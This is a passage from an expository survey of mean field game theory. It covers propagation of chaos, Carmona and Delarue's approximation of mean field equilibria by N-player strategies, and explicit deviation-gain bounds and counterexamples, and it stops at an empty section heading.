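In many models, the drift is an average of pairwise effects, b(x, m) = ∫φ(x, y) m(dy), with φ Lipschitz. The averaging model is one example, with φ(x, y) = a(y − x). For these models, the coupling argument needs only the average of φ(Y_i, Y_j) over the other players j to be close to its expected value. It doesn't need the whole empirical measure of the copies to be close to μ. An average of N independent terms has an error of order 1/√N in any dimension, so the gap between a player and their copy is also of order 1/√N.

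If the drift is only Lipschitz in the distribution, the slow rate can occur. Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games*, give an example in which all players start at 0 and every coordinate drifts upward at speed W_1(m_N(t), γ_t), the distance between the players' empirical distribution and the law γ_t of a Brownian motion at time t. In the limit, the players' distribution is γ_t, so the drift is zero and each player follows a Brownian motion. But any N points are at a distance of at least order N^(−1/d) from γ_t, so N players drift upward at a speed of at least that order. The paper's introduction states a dimension-free coupling bound for every Lipschitz drift, which this example contradicts when d is greater than 2.

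### Small groups are closer to independence than coupling suggests

Coupling compares each player's path with the path of one particular copy. Independence depends only on distributions, which can be much closer than the paths. In the averaging model with 100 players, the gap between a player and their copy at time 1 was 0.041, but the W_2 distance between their distributions is 0.0043, because the random fluctuations of the average raise the variance of a player's state only from 0.432 to 0.438.

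For k players out of N, the W_2 distance between their joint distribution and that of k independent copies is about 0.43k/N in this model when k/N is small, so the players in a small group become independent as N grows. For ten players out of 100 the distance is 0.042, while the upper bound from coupling is 0.13. For all 100 players it is 0.34, and it doesn't shrink as N grows, so the whole population never becomes independent in this sense.

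Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions*, proved that the same rate holds for a wide class of pairwise interactions, including Lipschitz ones and bounded ones that need not be continuous. The relative entropy between the law of k players and the law of k independent copies, which is zero only if the two laws coincide, is of order (k/N)², where earlier work had k/N. For Lipschitz interactions, the W_2 distance is therefore of order k/N instead of √(k/N). The dimension affects the constant but not the exponent. A Gaussian model much like the averaging model shows that the rate cannot be improved.

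The proof works with groups of every size at once. Let H_k(t) be the relative entropy for a group of k players.

1. Describe how the group moves using only its own members' states. Each member's drift also depends on outsiders, so replace that part by its expected value given the k states. By symmetry, this requires only the conditional law of one outsider, player k + 1.
2. Bound the growth of the entropy. The rate at which H_k increases is at most

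   C k³/N² + γk(H_(k+1) − H_k),

   where C and γ are constants. The first term comes from interactions inside the group, where each of the k members responds to k − 1 others with weight about 1/N. The second reflects what the group's states reveal about the outsider. The difference H_(k+1) − H_k is zero if the outsider's law, given those states, is exactly μ.
3. Apply Gronwall's inequality to bound H_k in terms of H_(k+1), then H_(k+1) in terms of H_(k+2), and so on up to the whole population. There a crude bound of order N is enough, because its effect on small groups is exponentially small in N.

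This first gives the bound k³/N². A second pass uses the estimate for three players to show that the interactions inside the group largely cancel, which improves the bound to k²/N². Physicists call such a chain of equations, where the equation for each group size depends on the one for the next size, the BBGKY hierarchy.

The theorem requires that the noise not vanish or depend on the crowd, and that the players start out nearly independent. The constant in the bound grows like e^(6γT), and the bound applies only when N is at least 6e^(γT). Arnese and Lacker extended the result to drifts that are not averages of pairwise effects but depend smoothly on the distribution. They assume six bounded derivatives in general, and two derivatives with respect to the distribution when d = 1.

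They also prove a version whose constant doesn't grow with time. This version cannot cover the averaging model, because the variance of the average, σ²t/N, grows without bound. With σ = 1 and 100 players, the average has typically moved by about 1 by time 100, so the limit equation is a poor description by then. If each player is also pulled toward a fixed point with strength λ, the average stays near that point, and the theorem applies when λ exceeds about 1.73a. Arnese and Lacker suspect that this restriction is unnecessary.

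In a game, a player's cost depends on the whole crowd, not on a small group. Estimates for small groups cannot make W_2(m_N, μ) smaller than the error of approximating μ by N points, so the error bound again depends on the dimension whenever the cost is only known to be Lipschitz in the distribution. For sufficiently smooth functions F of the distribution, the expected value of F(m_N) differs from F(μ) only by order 1/N in any dimension, because errors above and below the limit nearly cancel on average, as they did with the linear cost in the two-choice game.

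## How do Carmona and Delarue turn a mean field equilibrium into near-equilibrium strategies?

Propagation of chaos concerns players who all follow the same given rule. The approximation theorem also requires a rule that is optimal against the crowd it produces, and control over what happens when one player abandons it. Carmona and Delarue supplied both in their 2012 preprint, published in slightly expanded form in 2013.

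They make seven assumptions about the drift and the costs, and show that the game then has at least one MFE. Take any MFE, with flow μ(t), and let all N players start at the same point. Each player uses the strategy

a_i(t) = â(t, X_i(t), μ(t), u(t, X_i(t))),

where the function â comes from the drift and the costs, and the function u comes from the MFE. These strategies form an ε_N-Nash equilibrium with

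ε_N ≤ c N^(−1/(d+4)),

where d is again the dimension of the state and c does not depend on N. A player may deviate to any strategy whose expected total squared action, E∫|a(t)|²dt, is finite. The deviation may even depend on the random noise of all N players.

The players can compute μ, u and â before the game starts. Each player then needs to observe only their own state, so the strategies are distributed.

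### The seven assumptions

Actions can be any vectors, however large. The noise coefficient σ is a constant matrix, which may be zero in some or all directions. Carmona and Delarue make the following assumptions, which they label A.1 to A.7.

- A.1 and A.3: the drift is linear in the state and the action, b = b_0(t, m) + b_1(t)x + b_2(t)a. The distribution m enters only through b_0.
- A.2: the running cost f is convex in the state and action together, and strongly convex in the action. If the action changes from a to a′, f exceeds its tangent by at least κ|a′ − a|², for some constant κ > 0. The derivatives of f are Lipschitz.
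- A.4: the terminal cost g is convex in the state, with a Lipschitz derivative.
- A.5: b_0, b_1 and b_2 are bounded, and b_0 is Lipschitz in the distribution, measured by W_2. The costs are locally Lipschitz, which means that the Lipschitz constant may grow in proportion to the size of the states, actions and distributions.
- A.6: the derivative of f with respect to the action, taken at zero action, is bounded.
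- A.7: x · ∂_x g(0, δ_x) ≥ −c(1 + |x|), where δ_x is a crowd located entirely at x. The running cost satisfies the same inequality.

Local Lipschitz continuity matters because quadratic costs, the most common choice in applications, are not Lipschitz on the whole space. The boundedness of b_0 is more restrictive, since it rules out the averaging model of the previous section, where the drift contains a multiple of the crowd's average.

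Carmona and Delarue call A.7 a weak mean-reverting condition. If the whole crowd is at x and one player is at 0, the costs may pull this player toward the crowd, but the pull has to stay bounded however far away x is. Otherwise the players might keep moving toward their own average and drive it to infinity.

One of Carmona and Delarue's examples shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. The drift is the action a, the running cost is a²/2, and the terminal cost is r times the player's final state times the crowd's final average. Suppose r = −1, T = 1, and everyone starts at 1. If a player expects the final average to be z, the best action is the constant z, so the crowd ends at 1 + z. An MFE would require z = 1 + z, which is impossible. A.7 holds for r > 0 and fails for r < 0, but an MFE still exists for negative r unless rT = −1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

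The flocking game also violates A.7, because the pull on a player at 0 grows in proportion to the crowd's distance from 0. But its MFE is known explicitly, and Carmona and Delarue use A.7 only to prove that an MFE exists. The rest of their proof therefore applies to the flocking game.

### Pricing the state

Carmona and Delarue solve one player's problem against a fixed flow with Pontryagin's maximum principle, instead of the more usual value function and its Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The principle describes the player's optimal path together with an adjoint variable Y(t), which is the gradient of the value function at the player's current position. Y(t) is therefore the rate at which the remaining expected cost increases with the state.

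The Hamiltonian combines the running cost with the priced effect of the drift:

H(t, x, m, y, a) = b(t, x, m, a) · y + f(t, x, m, a).

An action that moves the state has an immediate cost f and a later cost of y per unit of movement. Since b is linear and f is strongly convex in the action, exactly one action, â(t, x, m, y), minimises H. This is the function used in the strategy above, and it is Lipschitz in x and y.

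The state and its price then satisfy two equations:

dX = b(t, X, μ(t), â) dt + σ dB, with X(0) = x_0,

dY = −∂_x H(t, X, μ(t), Y, â) dt + Z dB, with Y(T) = ∂_x g(X(T), μ(T)).

The first equation runs forward from a known starting point, and the second runs backward from the deadline, when the price equals the marginal terminal cost. Each contains the other's unknown, because the price determines the action and the state determines the final price. The process Z is also unknown. The term Z dB adjusts the price as new noise arrives, which is needed because Y(T) depends on noise up to time T but Y(t) may depend only on noise up to time t.

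The flocking game shows how this works. There H = ay + a²/2, so â = −y. The state does not appear in H, so the price has no drift, and Y(t) is the expected value of λ(X(T) − z) given what the player knows at time t. Here z is the crowd's final average. Trying Y(t) = k(t)(X(t) − z) gives the equation k′ = k² with k(T) = λ, whose solution is

k(t) = λ/(1 + λ(T − t)).

The action −Y is the mean field rule found earlier. Here Y is a function of time and state, u(t, x) = k(t)(x − z), which is Lipschitz in x with constant at most λ.

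In general, the maximum principle gives only a necessary condition for optimality. Under the convexity assumptions it is also sufficient, and it holds with a margin. Write J(β; μ) for the cost of a strategy β against the flow μ. If the two equations have a solution with action process â(t), then for every β

J(β; μ) ≥ J(â; μ) + κ E∫|β(t) − â(t)|² dt.

To see why, let U be the state under β. Since g is convex, g(U(T)) − g(X(T)) ≥ (U(T) − X(T)) · Y(T). Itô's formula, the chain rule for random motions, turns the right-hand side into an integral over time plus noise terms that average to zero. Adding the difference in running costs makes the integrand the amount by which H exceeds its tangent, which is at least κ|β − â|².

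### Matching the crowd

Replacing the arbitrary flow μ(t) in both equations with the law of X(t) gives a forward–backward equation of McKean–Vlasov type. Every solution is an MFE, and the equation plays the role of the pair of partial differential equations in Lasry and Lions's approach.

When T is short, one can expect to solve the system by repeated guessing, as with the McKean–Vlasov equation of the previous section. For longer horizons, Carmona and Delarue use Schauder's fixed point theorem. Roughly, a continuous map from a closed convex set into a compact subset of itself has a fixed point. Their map takes a guess for the law of the whole path, solves the control problem for that guess, and returns the law of the optimal path.

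1. Suppose first that the derivatives of f and g in the state are bounded. Then the price Y is bounded, and so is the action. The fourth moment of the path therefore stays below a constant that is the same for every guess. The set of laws that respect this bound is convex, and the map sends it into a compact part of itself.
2. Continuity of the map follows from the margin κ. If two guesses are close, each optimal control is nearly optimal for the other guess, so the controls must be close too.
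3. Quadratic costs have unbounded derivatives, so Carmona and Delarue approximate them by costs with bounded derivatives that agree with the originals on larger and larger regions. Each approximation has an MFE.
4. To bound these equilibria all at once, they compare each optimal control first with its own average and then with doing nothing. A.7 enters here and keeps the average state from escaping to infinity. A subsequence then converges to an MFE of the original game.

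Schauder's theorem does not rule out several equilibria, but the approximation result doesn't need uniqueness, since each MFE yields its own near-equilibrium strategies. The published version adds a uniqueness result for running costs that split into a part depending on the state and the distribution and a part depending on the state and the action. If the first part and the terminal cost satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition, there is at most one MFE. The Lasry–Lions inequality need not be strict, because strong convexity forces any two equilibria to have the same control. The printed proof leaves out a term that appears when b_0 depends on the distribution, so it is valid only when b_0 does not.

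### Why the price is a Lipschitz function of the state

The strategy requires a value of the adjoint variable Y for every state a player might reach, including states that the MFE path rarely visits. The function u(t, x) gives the initial value of Y for a player who starts at x at time t and faces the equilibrium flow. Along the optimal path, Y(t) = u(t, X(t)).

To show that u is Lipschitz, start two players at x and x′, with actions a and a′ and initial prices Y and Y′. Applying the inequality with the margin κ in both directions and adding the results gives

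2κ E∫|a − a′|² dt ≤ (x′ − x) · (Y′ − Y).

If the actions and starting points are close, so are the paths, and then so are the adjoint variables. Hence |Y′ − Y|² is at most a constant times |x′ − x|² + |x′ − x| |Y′ − Y|. So |Y′ − Y| is at most another constant times |x′ − x|, and this constant is the same at all times t.

The feedback rule that combines u and â is Lipschitz in the state because both functions are. The function â need not be smooth in the distribution, because each player uses the precomputed μ(t) rather than the players' actual distribution m_N(t).

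### What happens when everybody follows the rule

Let J be the cost in the mean field equilibrium. Carmona and Delarue first prove that if all N players use the rule, each has a cost close to J.

The coupling argument and the sampling estimate of Horowitz and colleagues together show that the mean square gap between each player's state and that of an independent copy facing μ is at most a constant times N^(−2/(d+4)). The mean square W_2 distance between the empirical distribution of the players' states and μ(t) has the same bound. The gap in actions is at most a constant times the gap in states.

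The last step is to bound the effect of these gaps on the costs. Because the costs are only locally Lipschitz, a difference in cost is at most the gap multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the states and actions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expected product by the product of the two root mean squares. The factor has bounded second moments, since u grows at most linearly, and the root mean square gap is of order N^(−1/(d+4)). Each player's cost therefore differs from J by at most this order.

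### What happens when one player leaves

Suppose player 1 switches to another strategy β, and assume for now that E∫|β|²dt is at most some constant A. Carmona and Delarue keep the other players' actions unchanged, so this is an open-loop comparison. The others' states may still change, because their drift contains b_0(t, m_N).

Gronwall's inequality shows that the mean square change in each of the other states is at most

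(c/N) E∫|β − a_1|² dt.

The bound here is 1/N because A.5 controls b_0 only through W_2, and a player who moves a distance D can shift the empirical measure by as much as D/√N in W_2. The shift in W_1 is only D/N, so control through W_1 would give 1/N². The 1/N term does not change the overall rate, because it is smaller than the sampling error N^(−2/(d+4)) in every dimension.

Under these assumptions, the estimate also holds if the other players keep their feedback rules and react. Because the rule is Lipschitz, their actions then change by at most a constant times the change in their own states. Gronwall's inequality controls this extra term and gives the same estimate with a larger constant.

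The crowd that player 1 faces can differ from μ(t) because player 1 is part of it, the other players have moved slightly away from their copies, and the N − 1 copies are only a finite sample. Player 1's weight contributes order 1/N to the squared W_2 distance from μ(t), and the other two effects contribute at most order N^(−2/(d+4)). Player 1's cost is therefore at least J(β; μ) minus a constant times N^(−1/(d+4)), where J(β; μ) is the cost of β in the mean field problem.

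In the mean field problem nobody can do better than J. Combining the two comparisons,

cost after deviating ≥ J(β; μ) − C N^(−1/(d+4)) ≥ J − C N^(−1/(d+4)) ≥ cost before deviating − C′ N^(−1/(d+4)).

The middle inequality needs some care because β may depend on every player's noise, whereas the mean field problem contains only one player's. The proof of the maximum principle still works, since it requires only that B_1 remain a Brownian motion given everything player 1 knows, so that its future movements are unpredictable. This holds because the other players' noise is independent of B_1. Their noise also doesn't affect player 1's costs when the flow is fixed, so knowing it helps player 1 in the finite game only to the extent that the players' actual distribution differs from μ.

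By the same estimates, the other players' costs also stay within order N^(−1/(d+4)) of J when player 1 deviates with bounded effort.

### Ruling out extreme deviations

The constant in these estimates grows with A, so the argument doesn't yet cover players who deviate with enormous effort. Convexity does. Carmona and Delarue show that player 1's cost is at least

−c + (κ/4 − c/N) E∫|β|² dt.

Once N is large enough that the bracket stays above a positive constant, any sufficiently large effort has a cost above J. One can therefore choose A so that no deviation beyond it is profitable.

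The theorem as printed covers every N ≥ 1, but this last step works only when N exceeds some threshold N_0, and the claim can fail in smaller games. In one counterexample, T = 1, every player starts at 0, the drift is the action a, the running cost is a²/2, and the terminal cost is −10 times the average of the players' squared states. All seven assumptions hold. In the mean field game no player can affect the average, so the optimal action is 0. In the N-player game, a constant action a adds a²/2 to a player's running cost and lowers their expected terminal cost by 10a²/N. With fewer than 20 players, the net saving is positive and grows without limit as a increases. With 100 players and σ = 1, a player can save at most about 0.012.

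### The flocking game with 100 players

In the flocking game, the deviation gain can be computed exactly, which shows how much a player benefits from information about the others. Take λ = T = σ = 1 and let all 100 players start at 0. Under the mean field rule, each player steers toward 0 at rate 1/(2 − t) per unit of distance.

| Situation | Player 1's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Mean field game | 0.34657 |
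| All 100 players use the mean field rule | 0.34407 |
| Player 1 deviates optimally, seeing only their own state | 0.34405 |
| Player 1 deviates optimally, seeing everyone's state | 0.34344 |

Players have a slightly lower cost in the finite game than in the mean field game because each player is part of the average they are trying to reach. Taking this influence into account can lower the cost by only 0.000025 for a player who sees only their own state. A player who also observes the other 99 can predict where the average will end up and steer toward that point instead of 0, which increases the reduction to 0.00064, about 0.2% of the cost.

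The players in this game don't interact through the drift, so the other players' states don't change when player 1 deviates, and the whole effect comes from the terminal cost. For N = 100 and d = 1, the theorem's factor N^(−1/(d+4)) is 0.40, hundreds of times the true gain, before it is multiplied by c.

Carmona and Delarue describe their rate as "not optimal". Halving the bound requires 32 times as many players in one dimension and 16,384 times as many in ten. Most of this slowness comes from the sampling estimate. The proof doesn't depend on how that estimate is derived, so a better one would directly improve the rate.

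### Later versions

Carmona and Delarue made the argument part of a much larger treatment in their 2018 book, *Probabilistic Theory of Mean Field Games with Applications I*. They develop two forward–backward systems for games without common noise, the random shocks that hit all players at once. In one system the backward variable represents the value function, and the other comes from Pontryagin's principle, as in the 2013 paper. They then give a general existence theory based on Schauder's theorem and extend it to games in which players respond to the distribution of actions as well as states.

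Carmona and Delarue (2018) make the link to finite games in their second volume, *Probabilistic Theory of Mean Field Games with Applications II*, in a chapter of about 90 pages on convergence and approximation. It follows two chapters on the master equation, an equation for a player's value as a function of time, their own state and the whole population's distribution.

Delarue's 2022 lecture slides give a short version of the approximation theorem for games where the drift equals the action and the running cost of effort is quadratic. The rule is then minus the gradient of the value function. The proof follows the same steps as in 2013, including freezing the other players' actions and treating very large controls separately. The starting points may now be random, provided they have a finite moment of order greater than 4. With Fournier and Guillin's sampling estimate, the error becomes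 N^(−1/max(d,4)), with an extra logarithmic factor when d = 4.

The slides also describe a strategy that uses the actual population distribution instead of the precomputed μ(t). If the master equation has a smooth solution, each player can insert the current empirical measure m_N(t) into that solution. Players need to observe the whole population, but their strategy adjusts when the population drifts from its expected path.

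## How small is the deviation gain for a given number of players?

Carmona and Delarue proved a bound of order N^(−1/(d+4)) for a large class of games, but the true deviation gain in a particular game can be far smaller, as it is in the flocking game. Part of this gap comes from how the crowd enters a player's costs, and part from how the proof estimates differences in cost. The bound also contains a constant that can grow quickly with the length of the game.

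### When only averages matter

Huang, Malhamé and Caines had already obtained a better rate in 2006, for games in which players affect one another only through averages. Each player's state is a single number. Its drift is the average of f(X_i, a_i, X_j) over all players j, and the running cost is an average of the same kind. The functions are bounded and Lipschitz, and actions lie in a bounded interval. If everyone uses the mean field rule, a player who switches to another rule based on their own state can lower their cost by at most order N^(−1/2).

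As with pairwise interactions in propagation of chaos, the coupling argument needs only the average of f(x, a, Y_j) over independent copies Y_j of the other players to be close to its expected value. The error of such an average is of order 1/√N in any dimension.

For example, 10,000 random points leave large gaps in a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, yet the average of each coordinate is typically off by only 0.003. The gaps can affect a cost that depends on the whole distribution, but not one that depends only on a few averages.

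Huang and colleagues also allow several types of player with different drifts. If the share of some type in the finite population differs from its share in the limit by δ_N, the bound becomes of order N^(−1/2) + δ_N. When the types are random, δ_N is of order N^(−1/2).

Deviators who see everyone's state are harder to handle because they can make their own state x depend on the others' states. The terms f(x, a, Y_j) are then no longer independent, and their errors need not cancel. Huang and colleagues treat this case when f(x, a, y) is a function of x and a times a function of y, plus a function of y alone. The average over the other players can then be separated from x and a, which the deviator controls directly, and it stays close to its limit. They prove that the gain from these deviations tends to zero, but they don't give a rate.

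The order N^(−1/2) also appears in games where players jump among finitely many states at rates that they control. Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games*, obtained it with a coupling argument, for both open-loop and feedback strategies. With K states, the distribution of players is a list of K shares, and each share in a random sample is off by order 1/√N. The expected error summed over all states is at most √((K − 1)/N), which is 0.22 for six states and 100 players. This bound can still grow quickly with dimension, because K can. If the states form a grid with ten points along each of ten axes, K is 10^10, and the bound is useless for any realistic population.

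### The exact gain in the flocking game

Quadratic costs also separate into products of this kind, and they lead to linear rules, so one can compute the gain exactly. In the flocking game with λ = T = 1 and every player starting at m, the mean field rule is −(x − m)/(2 − t). Suppose everyone except player 1 uses this rule, and player 1 sees all the states.

1. Let M(t) be the average state of the other N − 1 players. Player 1 wants to finish near M(1). Player 1's own weight in the population average slightly weakens this wish, but ignoring it changes the gain only by order 1/N².
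2. The others' rule shrinks any gap between M and m, by a factor 1/(2 − t) on average between time t and time 1. Player 1's best forecast of M(1) is therefore m + (M(t) − m)/(2 − t).
3. The best reply steers toward this forecast instead of m, at the same rate 1/(2 − t). At any given state, the two rules differ by (M(t) − m)/(2 − t)².
4. In a linear-quadratic problem like this one, a strategy's excess cost over the optimum is half the expected integral of a squared difference. The difference is between the action taken and the action that the optimal rule would prescribe at the same state. The gain is therefore half the integral of Var(M(t))/(2 − t)⁴ from 0 to 1.
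5. Solving the equation for M gives Var(M(t)) = σ²t(2 − t)/(2(N − 1)). Hence

gain ≈ (σ²/(4(N − 1))) ∫ t/(2 − t)³ dt = σ²/(16(N − 1)),

since the integral from 0 to 1 equals 1/4.

For N = 100 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.00063, close to the exact value of 0.00064 in the earlier table. For a player who sees only their own state, the gain from deviating comes entirely from their own weight in the average and is about σ²/(4N²).

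In d dimensions, with the same cost in every coordinate, the gain and the cost are both d times as large as in one dimension, so the gain is the same fraction of the cost. It is still of order 1/N, and for 100 players in ten dimensions it is about 0.006.

Even if the constant c in Carmona and Delarue's bound were 1, the bound for 100 players in one dimension would exceed a player's entire cost. It would take about 10^16 players for the bound to guarantee a gain of at most 0.00063.

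The flocking game violates condition A.7 but meets a weaker condition under which an MFE exists. Carmona and Delarue give this condition for terminal costs of the form ½(qx + q̄z)², where x is a player's final state and z is the crowd's final average. In one dimension, A.7 requires q·q̄ ≥ 0, while the weaker condition requires only q(q + q̄) ≥ 0. The flocking game has q = 1 and q̄ = −1, so q·q̄ = −1 and q(q + q̄) = 0.

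### Where the square root comes from

Huang and Yang (2021), in *Linear quadratic mean field games*, trace the usual rate of 1/√N to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which many proofs use to turn errors in the state into errors in the cost. The inequality ignores the signs of the errors, so the resulting bound misses the cancellation between errors above and below the limit.

The flocking game with σ = 1 and 100 players shows how much precision this loses. Suppose everyone uses the mean field rule and m = 0. Replacing the limit 0 by the average X̄ changes the terminal cost from ½X_i² to ½(X_i − X̄)², which adds −X_iX̄ + ½X̄². At time 1, the standard deviation of X_i is 0.71 and that of X̄ is 0.071, so Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the expected size of X_iX̄ by 0.05. But X_i and X̄ are almost uncorrelated, and the expected value of X_iX̄ is only 0.005. Including the ½X̄² term, the expected cost falls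 by 0.0025.

A deviator with full information can undo part of this cancellation by following the average, but the effort this takes keeps the gain at order 1/N. Let h be the root mean square difference between the deviator's actions and those under the mean field rule. In the mean field game, such a deviation raises the cost by at least h²/2. The deviator also finishes closer to M(1), which lowers the cost by at most hs, where s is the standard deviation of M(1). The gain is therefore at most hs − h²/2, which never exceeds s²/2. Since s² is σ²/(2(N − 1)), this bound is 0.0025 for 100 players, four times the true gain.

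The same reasoning works in other games where the players don't interact through the drift, provided that the cost of effort is strongly convex and the marginal cost of a player's state varies smoothly with a few averages over the population. But in the two-choice game with the kinked cost, players are indifferent between A and B in the limit, so deviating carries no such penalty, and the gain is of order 1/√N.

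Huang and Yang proved a bound of order 1/N on the deviation gain for linear-quadratic games in general, including games with interaction through the drift and common noise. Their result also allows each player's own noise to depend on that player's action, and the deviator to observe all N states. Earlier work on such games usually gave only 1/√N. The only previous bound of order 1/N that Huang and Yang knew of was by Basna, Hilbert and Kolokoltsov, for games with finitely many states.

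Their proof solves the deviator's problem directly, in all N states, instead of comparing the finite game with the limit through a chain of inequalities. The solution is a quadratic function whose coefficients form a matrix with N × N blocks. The other players are interchangeable, so at most four of these blocks are distinct. After multiplication by suitable powers of N, the blocks satisfy a small system of Riccati equations, which are ordinary differential equations with quadratic terms, like k′ = k² in the flocking game. The size of this system does not grow with N. Comparing its solution with the cost under the mean field rule shows that the two costs differ by order 1/N. The theorem assumes that two low-dimensional Riccati equations have solutions over the whole period. This can be checked before the game starts.

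The table compares these bounds with all constants set to 1. The last row gives the actual gain in the flocking game with σ = 1.

| Result | Games covered | Order | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmona and Delarue | convex costs, d = 1 | N^(−1/5) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Carmona and Delarue | convex costs, d = 10 | N^(−1/14) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Huang and colleagues | interaction through averages, own-state deviations | N^(−1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
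| Cecchin and Fischer | finitely many states | N^(−1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Huang and Yang | linear-quadratic | 1/N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Exact calculation | flocking game | 1/(16(N − 1)) | 0.00063 | 0.000006 |

### Longer games

For the flocking game with general λ and T, the calculation above gives

gain ≈ (σ²/(4(N − 1))) · (λT/(1 + λT))².

The gain stays below σ²/(4(N − 1)) however long the game lasts. For 100 players and σ = 1, this bound is about 0.0025. The mean field rule pulls every player toward the same fixed point, so random movements of the average die out. General bounds cannot rely on such a pull, and the Gronwall factor in their coupling argument grows exponentially with the length of the game.

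Discrete-time games, where players choose an action at each of a sequence of steps, are the easiest place to see whether this growth is real or only a weakness of the proofs. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, proved an approximation theorem for such games with infinitely many steps. Each step of delay multiplies a cost by a discount factor below 1, and a deviator's rule may use only the time and their own state. The costs may be unbounded, but the discounting has to outweigh their possible growth from step to step. The theorem guarantees that the gain is as small as desired once N is large enough, but it gives no rate, so we can't tell from it whether 100 players are enough or a billion are needed.

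Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, supplied explicit rates. In their games, states and actions are finite in number, each step costs between 0 and 1 (they use rewards in the same range), and a game lasts H steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two crowds that follow the same rule. If L is not 1, the deviation gain is at most of order

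H²(L^H − 1)/((L − 1)√N).

The proof bounds the error one step at a time. Given everyone's current state, the players move independently, so each step adds a new sampling error of order 1/√N. Each step also multiplies the existing error by up to L, so the total error after H steps is bounded by a geometric sum.

If a player's movements don't depend on the crowd, L is at most 1 and the bound is of order H³/√N, which is still weak for long games. No player can save more than H in total, so the bound is informative only when it is below H. With a constant of 1, this requires N to exceed H⁴, which is 10,000 players for ten steps and 100 million for 100 steps. If L = 2, the threshold is about 100 million players for ten steps and 4 × 10^14 for 20 steps.

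### A game in which the crowd tips over

Yardim and colleagues also prove that the number of players needed for a small deviation gain sometimes has to grow exponentially with the horizon H. They construct a game with six states and two actions that has a unique MFE. For every H and N, either N is at least a constant times 2^H, or the players' deviation gain is at least a constant times H. Total costs lie between 0 and H, so the gain cannot be of larger order than H.

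Half of the crowd starts on the left and half on the right. On odd steps, each player chooses action A or B. On even steps, each player moves to the left or the right at random, with probabilities that depend on how the crowd was just divided. If the division was exactly even, both sides are equally likely. In the infinite game the crowd therefore stays evenly divided, and the equilibrium rule is to choose A and B with equal probability.

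A finite crowd never stays exactly evenly divided for long. Suppose that the probability of moving to one side rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share that determines it rises from 40% to 60%. An imbalance then grows about fivefold in each round of two steps. If 5,050 of 10,000 players start on the same side, the larger side has about 52.5% of the players after one round, 62.5% after two and everyone after three. With a million players, a typical starting imbalance is ten times smaller as a share of the population, and the collapse takes five rounds instead of three, a delay of only four steps.

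Once the whole crowd is on one side, choosing A and B with equal probability is a poor reply. With these costs, the mean field rule then loses a fixed amount per round, on average, compared with the best reply, so the total gain from deviating grows in proportion to H.

The approximation theorem still holds for this game, since for any fixed H the gain tends to zero as N grows. But the number of players needed to make the gain small grows exponentially with H. When H is large compared with log N, the proof suggests that a rule other than the MFE, the same at every step and suited to a one-sided crowd, has only a small deviation gain per step.

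Errors grow more slowly when the Lipschitz constant is smaller. Yardim and colleagues note that, for any Lipschitz constant L and any small ε > 0, a more complicated game of the same kind needs a population of order (L − ε)^H.

### Discounting instead of a deadline

They obtain similar results for games with no final step, in which the crowd's distribution stays constant in equilibrium. Let γ be the discount factor. A step that lies 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead still counts for roughly a third of its full cost, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. If one step of the crowd's evolution never stretches distances, the deviation gain is at most of order

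(1 − γ)^(−3)/√N.

Without that condition, the gain can shrink more slowly as N grows. For γ above 0.71, Yardim and colleagues construct games like the one above in which the gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.9 the exponent is −0.15, so it takes about 96 times as many players to halve this lower bound. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 6 × 10^20 times as many. The rate in N can be as slow as one likes if the players are patient enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1. In a game with a fixed deadline, by contrast, the horizon affects only the constant, and the gain eventually shrinks like 1/√N.

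### Finding the equilibrium

All these bounds assume the players know the MFE. If they use a rule that is only approximately optimal in the mean field game, its error adds to the finite-population error. Yardim and colleagues show that computing even an approximate MFE can be hard when the mean field game approximates the finite game well. With only two time steps and movements that don't depend on the crowd, the problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game with finitely many players. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Fast methods exist under additional conditions, for example when movements don't depend on the crowd and the costs satisfy a monotonicity condition.

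## Where are the Lipschitz assumptions needed, and what replaces them?

Carmona and Delarue rely on the drift being Lipschitz in the crowd, the feedback rule being Lipschitz in the player's state, and the costs being Lipschitz in both. The condition on the feedback rule is the most restrictive because optimal rules often jump. Random noise can compensate for these jumps, but only if it acts in every direction.

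### What breaks in the proof

If the drift is Lipschitz in the distribution, one player's deviation has only a small effect on everyone else. Without this condition, the effect can be large. Suppose there is no noise, all players start at 0, and the game lasts one unit of time. Player i's drift is a_i + 1 when the crowd's average is positive, a_i − 1 when it is negative, and a_i when it is exactly 0. The running cost is a²/2, and the terminal cost is minus the crowd's average. In the mean field game no player can affect the average, so choosing a = 0 is optimal and the crowd stays at 0. In the finite game, player 1 can move slightly to the right with a running cost close to 0. The average becomes positive, all N players move right at speed 1, and player 1's total cost falls by almost 1, however large N is. If the drift were instead a_i plus L times the average, a shift of d/N in the average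 would grow to at most e^L · d/N.

The coupling argument needs a Lipschitz feedback rule because it compares each player with a copy that uses the same rule at a slightly different state. Suppose the rule is to move away from 0 at speed 1. A player at 0.01 and a copy at −0.01 move in opposite directions, and without noise they are 2.02 apart after one unit of time. Gronwall's inequality does not apply, because the velocities of two players on opposite sides of 0 differ by 2 however close the players are, so no constant multiple of the gap between them bounds that difference.

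Finally, Lipschitz costs differ between two crowds by at most a constant times the distance between them. If costs are only continuous, the deviation gain can still vanish, but more slowly. In the two-choice game played once, let option A cost 0.6 + √|x − 0.6|, where x is the share of players on A. The gain shrinks like N^(−1/4), from about 0.11 for 100 players to 0.035 for 10,000. If the cost jumps, as in the discontinuous version of that game, the gain may not vanish.

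### Why optimal rules jump

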